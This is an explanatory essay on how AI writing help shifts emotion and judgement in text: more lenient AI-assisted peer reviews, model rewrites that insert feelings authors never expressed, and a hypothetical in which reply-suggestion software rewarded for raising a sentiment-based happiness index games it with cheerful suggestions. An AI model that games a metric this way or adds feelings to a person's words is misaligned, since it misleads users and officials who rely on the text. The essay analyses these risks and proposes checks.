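Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not for differences between reviewers. Emi argues that if reviewers used AI only to phrase their own opinions, their average score would match everyone else's, so their higher scores show that they also let AI judge the papers. This holds only if both groups would have been equally generous without AI. Reviewers who are short of time may be more likely to use a chatbot and more reluctant to reject a paper they have barely read.

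In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found a similar gap at the 2024 and 2025 conferences. They compared reviews of 10,945 papers that had at least one review with signs of AI help and one without. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were higher than in the others, by 0.24 points for human-written papers and 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers.

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human ones mainly when the paper was weak. When another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less out of 10, the difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points. Among accepted papers, it was close to zero.

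Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conference on its own. It scored them 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than human reviewers did, and almost all its ratings were between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. Nobody chose whether to use AI in this test, so the higher scores came from the model's leniency rather than from differences between reviewers.

Real reviewers who used AI gave scores far closer to other people's than to GPT-4o's, which suggests that most of them set their own scores or corrected the model's. A gap of roughly 0.3 points would arise if one in five reviewers adopted a score 1.6 points too high and the others scored as they would have without AI. It would also arise if nobody copied a score and the people who use AI were a little more generous. The reviews alone don't show which explanation is right, but a conference could find out by randomly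 deciding which reviewers may use a chatbot.

Small differences in scores may still affect decisions. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of papers at the 2024 conference, matched on topic and scores, in which only one paper had an AI-assisted review. That paper's chance of acceptance was 3.1 percentage points higher on average, and 4.9 points higher if its scores were borderline. The AI-assisted reviews were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the papers or the reviewers may have contributed.

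### Rewriting personal stories

Essays and reviews mostly present arguments. Writing about one's own life reveals more about the writer's feelings, so changes to its emotional language matter more. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 300 true personal stories from oral histories, written recollections and social media posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply rewrite it.

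When asked to improve the stories, the models used 14.4% more emotion words on average, 8.6% fewer first-person pronouns and 31.4% fewer contractions. All three models used more emotion words. The count combines all emotions, so the stories may have become happier, sadder or both.

The increase is smaller than those Abdulhai and colleagues found in the student essays. The stories were probably more emotional to begin with, and the models, instructions and counting method also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models exaggerate less.

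Leaving out the word "improve" made almost no difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third overall. It worked best for emotion words, roughly halving the change, and hardly helped with first-person pronouns. The instruction seems better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them.

A language model's revision can also add feelings that the author never expressed. In one story, the author saw that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash", became worried, and sent a message to ask if they were all right. Claude was told to preserve the voice and emotional tone, but it replaced the plain statement of worry with "Something inside me shifted." Where the author had described pure happiness at helping someone, Claude wrote that the feeling was "Not proud, not accomplished", which the author had never said.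 Both versions still describe a kind act that made the author happy.

Van Nuenen nevertheless concludes that the rewriting mainly changed style and kept the content. The embeddings of the originals and the rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model but a different baseline, and concluded that rewriting changes meaning. A rewrite can be much closer to its original than an unrelated text is, but still much further from it than the author's own revision would be. Neither comparison can detect a made-up feeling or a reversed reason, which may involve only a few words, so someone has to read the two versions side by side to find these changes.

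### Whether signs of mood survive

Rewriting could also make people's texts more alike, making it harder for readers and software to tell who is unhappy. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this for lasting traits rather than passing moods. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts by people whose traits they knew, mostly from questionnaires, then checked how well software trained on the original texts could predict the traits from each version. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

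| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

Even the original texts allowed only modest predictions, so drops that look small removed much of the software's advantage over guessing. For personality, that advantage fell from 0.144 to 0.088, a loss of about two fifths. The software lost nearly half of its advantage for empathy and most of it for age group. Software trained on rewritten texts might do better, because it could learn new clues, but Sourati and colleagues did not test this.

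People high in neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious or low, used more negative emotion words, and this correlation was about the same before rewriting (0.190) and after (0.199). This result is the closest to mood, and it suggests that rewritten text can still show who tends to feel bad. Other emotional signals weakened. In one set of texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, but rewriting shrank the gap from a d of 0.25 to 0.09.

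Sourati and colleagues counted a link as lost when it was no longer statistically significant, which exaggerates some of the losses. For example, the link between extraversion and pronouns counts as lost, although the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055.

Rewriting can shift the average level of emotion in people's texts even when the correlation between emotional language and the writers' traits survives. If a model increased everyone's negative words by 30%, the most anxious writers would still use the most, and the correlation between anxiety and negative words would stay the same, but every text would sound gloomier than its author had made it.

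The effect of rewriting on signs of a passing mood is less clear, because a trait questionnaire does not measure how someone felt on the day they wrote. In one of van Nuenen's examples, a young person wrote about a recent breakup in long, breathless sentences that ended with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 split the post into tidy sentences and ended it with "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." Both endings would score the same for distress on a word list. A friend reading the second version might think the writer was coping better, though van Nuenen did not ask readers to compare the two.

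## What suggestions could do to a happiness index built on text

Suppose a messaging company scores the sentiment of its users' messages and publishes the average as a measure of how happy they are. The company also suggests replies, using software that it rewards for raising the average. The software could do this by making people happier, but suggesting more cheerful messages would be much easier. No one is known to have built such a system.

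Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Exam results, for example, are a worse guide to what pupils know if their teachers drilled them on past papers all year. A happiness index works, as far as it does, because happy people tend to choose happier words. Software that suggests happier words can raise the index without affecting anyone's mood.

### The arithmetic

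The average sentiment after the company switches on suggestions is

new average = (1 − s)(m + d) + s × a

where s is the share of messages that are suggestions, m is the old average, d is any change in the average of what people type themselves, and a is the average of the suggestions they send.

In the first chat experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, s was 0.143. The other values here are invented. On a scale from −1 to 1, let the old average m be 0.10 and the suggestions' average a be 0.40, and let people type exactly as before, so that d is 0. The new average is then

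(0.857 × 0.10) + (0.143 × 0.40) = 0.143

The index has risen by 43%, although six out of seven messages are no more cheerful than before. The percentage is large partly because the old average was close to zero. If m were 0.30 and a were 0.60, the index would still rise by 0.043 points, but the increase would be only 14%.

Setting d to 0 also assumes that the suggestions replaced messages of average tone. People probably use them mostly for thanks and acknowledgements, which would have been friendly anyway. If the replaced messages would have averaged 0.30, the messages that people still type average only 0.067, so d is −0.033 and the index rises to 0.114 instead of 0.143. The size of the rise depends on how much more cheerful each suggestion is than the message it replaced.

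Suggestions could also make people type more cheerfully. Hohenstein and colleagues estimated the effect on a partner's typing at about 0.03 points at this level of use, though their second experiment did not support it. If d is 0.03, the index would reach 0.169.

The software could raise the index by making its suggestions more cheerful or by getting people to use more of them. The table shows the new average if the old average was 0.10 and what people type stays the same.

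| Share of messages that are suggestions | Suggestions average 0.40 | Suggestions average 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Suggestions could also shift the index by changing how many messages people send. The index averages over messages, not people, so someone who sends twenty quick acknowledgements counts for more than someone who writes one long complaint. In the chat experiment, people with smart replies sent about 10% more messages per minute. Software that offered smart replies mainly in pleasant conversations could raise the average by adding messages to them.

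### Why ordinary safeguards would not stop the drift

The company might require every suggestion to be nearly as likely as the one it replaces, as Arnold and colleagues did when they reranked phrases for restaurant reviews. This would keep out absurd suggestions, but many messages have several plausible answers that differ in tone. "OK", "Sounds good" and "Sounds great, thanks!" could all follow a proposal to meet at six, and the software could meet the requirement while always choosing the most cheerful one. Random errors in sentiment scores tend to cancel out over millions of messages, but these small shifts would not, because they all go in the same direction.

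Tracking user satisfaction would not protect much against this drift either. People in the restaurant and Outlook studies tended to like the more positive suggestions, so a company that watched ratings and complaints might see the drift as an improvement. Users would object to suggestions that clashed with what they wanted to say, but the software could learn to avoid those and still make routine messages more positive.

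If the company tunes its suggestions so that people accept more of them, and people prefer cheerful ones, the index could rise even though nobody is trying to raise it.

### Training on assisted text

A requirement that suggestions be likely becomes even weaker if developers train new models on messages that older models helped write. Once "Sounds great, thanks!" has become common, an even more enthusiastic reply may be likely enough to suggest.

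The effect depends on how much people still write themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each model's suggestions average 0.30 points above the text it learned from. The first model learns from text that averages 0.10, so its suggestions average 0.40. If 14.3% of messages are suggestions, the index rises to 0.143. A second model, trained on the resulting messages, raises it to 0.149, and later models bring it to about 0.150. Retraining adds very little because people still write most messages themselves, at the old average. If half the messages were suggestions, the first model would raise the index to 0.25 and later ones would bring it to 0.40.

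Both results assume that people's own typing stays the same. If people came to type as cheerfully as the average message they received, the index would keep rising with each new model, by 0.043 points at a 14.3% share, until the suggestions could not get any more cheerful.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, demonstrated a loop between people and a model, using faces instead of text. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

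A new group of people then did the task with the classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their mind. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56% of their first answers on average, and in 61% in the last block. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people, the bias did not grow.

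The researchers also tested why the classifier exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on accurate answers with a three-point lean towards sadness, it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it labelled every set sad, because there was no other pattern to learn and always choosing the slightly more common answer gave the best accuracy.

Text resembles the second case in that many different replies can follow the same message, and a model can't tell which one a person will choose. A slight preference for pleasant replies in the training data could therefore become a constant preference in the suggestions. But judging faces is a different task from writing, and the face experiment had correct answers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in messages.

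### How well text indexes tracked wellbeing to begin with

Facebook's Gross National Happiness index counted positive and negative words in millions of daily status updates. It followed a weekly cycle and rose on national holidays, which made it look plausible. But the holiday rises may only reflect greetings, since people write "Happy Thanksgiving" whether or not they are enjoying the day.

*Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (Wang, Kosinski and colleagues, 2012) compared the index with a standard life satisfaction questionnaire, which an average of 34 Facebook users answered each day for a year. The correlation was negative but not significant. Satisfaction was higher when status updates contained more negative words. The researchers concluded that the index was a valid measure of "neither mood nor well-being".

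That conclusion is too strong. Life satisfaction changes slowly, and an average of 34 answers has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, so most of the daily movement in the survey was probably noise. Grouping the answers by quarter reduces the noise but leaves only four points to compare. The questionnaire also measures satisfaction with life as a whole, so it is a poor test of whether the index followed mood. The study does show that a plausible weekly pattern is weak evidence that an index works.

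*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup wellbeing survey. Counties whose tweets used more of LIWC's positive words tended to have lower life satisfaction (r = −0.21), as did counties that scored higher on labMT, the word list behind the Twitter happiness index (r = −0.27).

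A few common words caused much of the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people in poorer, less satisfied counties used them more. Removing three words from LIWC's positive list changed its correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, and removing fifteen from labMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16.

Such an index is easy to manipulate. If dropping three words can reverse its relationship with happiness, software that adds a few common words can also change the index a great deal. "Good" and "love" are obvious candidates for suggested replies, such as "Sounds good" or "Love it!"

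Models trained on whole sentences or on people's survey answers did better than word lists. Jaidka and colleagues got the highest correlations, 0.51 to 0.64, from models they trained to predict the Gallup results directly from the counties' tweets. These models could learn, for example, that people mention "taxes" and "mortgages" more in prosperous places, although neither word expresses happiness. But they had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of data.

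The trained models performed much worse for individuals. Among 2,321 Facebook users, their scores had a correlation below 0.25 with reported wellbeing, and LIWC's positive words had a correlation of only 0.04. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* is more optimistic and describes language-based assessment as a promising alternative to surveys. The county results support that view for groups better than these results support it for individuals.

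### Better results for changes over time

Text-based measures have matched surveys better when researchers followed one population over time. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and tested them on a later period as well as on past data.

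| Emotion in the survey | Measure of tweets | Correlation, past data | Correlation, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Trained classifier for joy | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Happy | LIWC positive words | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Sad | Trained classifier for sadness | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sad | LIWC sadness words | 0.69 | 0.67 |

A simple word list tracked sadness well but failed to track happiness. The correlations of around 0.6 are respectable, since two weekly polls of support for Joe Biden before the 2020 US election correlated with each other at 0.66.

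Garcia and colleagues also found that tweets containing sadness words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. They suggest that users may partly be reporting how the people around them feel, which could explain why tweets reflected the mood of a population that mostly doesn't tweet.

In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) found even closer agreement over 20 days in Austria. An online newspaper asked its readers about their mood and collected 268,128 answers. The daily share of positive answers correlated at 0.93 with the sentiment of posts in the newspaper's own forum, and at 0.63 with that of Austrian tweets. The period was short and fell during the second wave of the pandemic, when the whole country was reacting to the same news. The study also measured passing mood, so it doesn't contradict the poor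 results for life satisfaction.

Tracking one population over time probably works better than comparing counties. A population's mix of dialects, ages and incomes stays roughly constant from week to week, whereas differences in that mix between counties can obscure differences in happiness. Suggestions would not stay constant, because a company can update its software for millions of people overnight, and the resulting jump in sentiment could look exactly like an improvement in the national mood. Comparisons over time, which have worked best so far, would therefore be especially vulnerable to manipulation.

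### Recent indexes that use language models

Newer indexes use language models to classify posts instead of counting words. For *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025), Iacus, Jain and colleagues trained a small model to detect 46 aspects of wellbeing, such as happiness, loneliness and purpose, and ran it on 2.6 billion US tweets. A related paper, *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), separates happiness from life satisfaction, because a person who tweets joyfully about an event may not be content with life.

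The model detected less talk of depression on Twitter in rural counties than in cities, even though more people in rural counties told health surveyors that their mental health was often poor. Iacus and colleagues attribute this to stronger stigma and poorer internet access in rural areas, though they did not measure stigma directly. After they accounted for how rural a county was and for the year, people in counties with more reported distress also expressed more of it online. They therefore describe the index as a measure of how readily people express a feeling in public rather than how many people have it.

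Writing suggestions could change how readily people write about their feelings. If rural users already say less about their distress, cheerful suggestions could hide it further, and an official who used the index to allocate mental health services might send too little help to rural counties.

*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared the same index with the World Values Survey in 30 countries and found a weak correlation of 0.25 for mental and subjective wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Religious expression correlated more strongly, at 0.58.

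The researchers suggest that wellbeing matched less well because the text measure included inner peace, depression and anxiety, while the survey measure included people's sense of control over their lives. This difference can't explain much of the gap. Happiness and depression had an almost perfect negative correlation across countries in the text data, so removing depression from the measure would hardly have changed how the countries ranked. Differences in who uses Twitter and what people are willing to post there are more likely reasons.

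Better language models also don't solve the problem of suggested words. Sarcasm and odd uses of "love" can mislead a word list, but a sincere-sounding suggestion can mislead even a good classifier, which will score "I'm so happy for you!" as happy whether the sender typed it or tapped a suggestion.

### Whether anyone's wellbeing would change

The arithmetic doesn't show that wellbeing would stay the same while the index rose, and the experiments on writing suggestions did not measure it.

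Smart replies made people seem more cooperative and warmer to their chat partners. That is one reason to expect some improvement in people's moods, since friendlier exchanges might cheer them up, but nobody asked whether the participants felt happier.

The benefit might also disappear once people realised how many of the messages they received were suggestions. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged love letters, apologies and condolence cards. When participants believed the writer had used AI, they rated the writer as less warm and trustworthy. Many of these experiments used imagined situations. A "Thanks!" sent by tapping a suggestion also matters less than a condolence card, but constant cheerful replies could come to mean very little.

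### Emotional contagion

Another possible route is emotional contagion, in which one person's feelings spread to others. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users so that some saw fewer positive posts from friends and others saw fewer negative ones. According to *Emotional Contagion*, in Matthew Salganik's digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect.

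The researchers concluded that emotions can spread online, "leading people to experience the same emotions without their awareness". But they counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. People might have picked up their friends' vocabulary, or avoided posting good news when everyone else seemed gloomy. Using this result to show that a happier index means happier people would be circular, because its evidence for the feelings also comes from counting words.

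According to Smithsonian Magazine, the psychologist John Grohol objected that counting words works badly on texts as short as status updates. This objection is weaker against the experiment than against an index, because random errors would affect all the groups alike and so can't easily explain why the groups differed. But they make it harder to interpret the difference.

In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used the weather instead of changing anyone's feed. Rain affected the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also of posts by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. The people in the rain plausibly did feel worse, whereas a suggested "Sounds great!" may have no feeling behind it to pass on. This study also measured only what people wrote.

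The Facebook experiment caused an outcry, partly because users had agreed only to the site's ordinary terms of service. A company that skewed suggestions to raise a happiness index would face the same objection, and it would be changing what people wrote to each other, not just what they read.

### Positive reframing

The best evidence that more positive language can improve mood comes from conversations with chatbots. Vannoy and colleagues describe an experiment that assigned people to either talk with a chatbot or write in a journal, on topics ranging from gratitude to personal difficulties. Wellbeing rose more among those who talked with the chatbot. The chatbot tended to reflect people's feelings back in slightly more positive language, and the people's own messages gradually became more positive too.

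The positive language may not have been the cause, since a chatbot, unlike a journal, also responds to what people write. In a larger experiment with 2,936 Americans, chatbots that led people through exercises such as savouring good moments or practising gratitude improved mood and life satisfaction in the short term, compared with a neutral chatbot. But in another study, gratitude exercises with a chatbot worked no better than the same exercises without one.

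People in these studies spent time thinking about their own lives, and in the larger experiment psychologists had designed the conversations for that purpose. Tapping "Sounds good!" on the way to a meeting takes hardly any thought. Suggestions that helped people find something good in a bad day might have a similar benefit, but rewarding software only for sentiment would not favor them over quick, cheerful replies.

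Wellbeing could even fall while the index rose. In an example from Robertson and colleagues, a sick person taps the suggested reply "Yes, doing great!" The reply raises the score, but the friend who receives it doesn't know to help. Complaints also sometimes get problems fixed, so people who find it easier to send thanks than to object may put up with more.

If suggestions do change wellbeing, the effect is probably small, so only a large experiment would detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.05, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups, one with suggestions and one without. They would also need to keep asking people how they feel for several weeks, since a better mood right after a pleasant chat might not last. A large messaging company could easily run such an experiment.

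### Checks that would protect an index

The simplest protection is to avoid rewarding suggestion software for raising the index. This removes the deliberate incentive, but the index could still drift if the company tuned suggestions to be accepted more often or trained new models on text written with their help.

The company can also record which words the software suggested. Analysts could then calculate s and a directly and see how much of a rise came from accepted suggestions. The records would not include text pasted in from a chatbot, or suggestions that people typed out or took ideas from without accepting them. When a chatbot rewrites a whole draft, it may not make sense to sort the words into the writer's and the software's.

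Analysts who don't have these records can look at which words moved the score. Dodds and colleagues call such comparisons "essential tests of any sentiment measurement". If most of a rise came from "great", "thanks" and "love" in the week of a software update, suggestions would be a likely cause. This check works best when the software repeats a few phrases. A language model that varies its wording would spread the rise over hundreds of words, and people also pick up new phrases without software.

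Scoring only typed text would exclude the tapped replies, but it can create an error in the opposite direction. In the example where people stopped typing their thank-yous, the average score of their typed messages fell from 0.10 to 0.067, which an analyst could mistake for a fall in happiness.

A better check is to withhold suggestions from a randomly chosen group. The difference between this group's index and everyone else's would show how much the suggestions had changed the index, including any effect on what people typed themselves. The company could then publish the index for the group without suggestions.

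This group would still receive messages from people who had suggestions. If cheerful messages make people reply more cheerfully, the group's average will rise and the comparison will understate the effect. Withholding suggestions from whole communities that mostly talk among themselves would reduce the problem, but it requires more people and is difficult when users have friends in many communities. People in the group may also get suggestions from another company's keyboard. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the index had changed, not whether anyone felt better.

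The company has to survey people regularly to find out whether a rise in the index goes with a rise in reported wellbeing. Analysts can then adjust the index when the two diverge. But surveys have problems too, such as low response rates and differences in how people use rating scales, and an adjustment goes out of date when the software changes. Garcia and colleagues warn that social media can change over time in ways that affect how it represents society, and they recommend updating researchers' statistical models.

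A text index is most useful for single days and small places, where there are too few survey answers to show whether the index is still accurate. A country that already asks 2,000 people about their mood every week has little need for a national text index.

The company could make better use of a limited survey by questioning random members of both the group with suggestions and the group without. If the index were 0.043 points higher in the group with suggestions but the two groups reported the same wellbeing, analysts would have good reason to subtract that difference. With 1,000 answers from each group, the margin of error on the difference in wellbeing would be about 0.09 standard deviations, so the survey could rule out a large improvement but not a small one.
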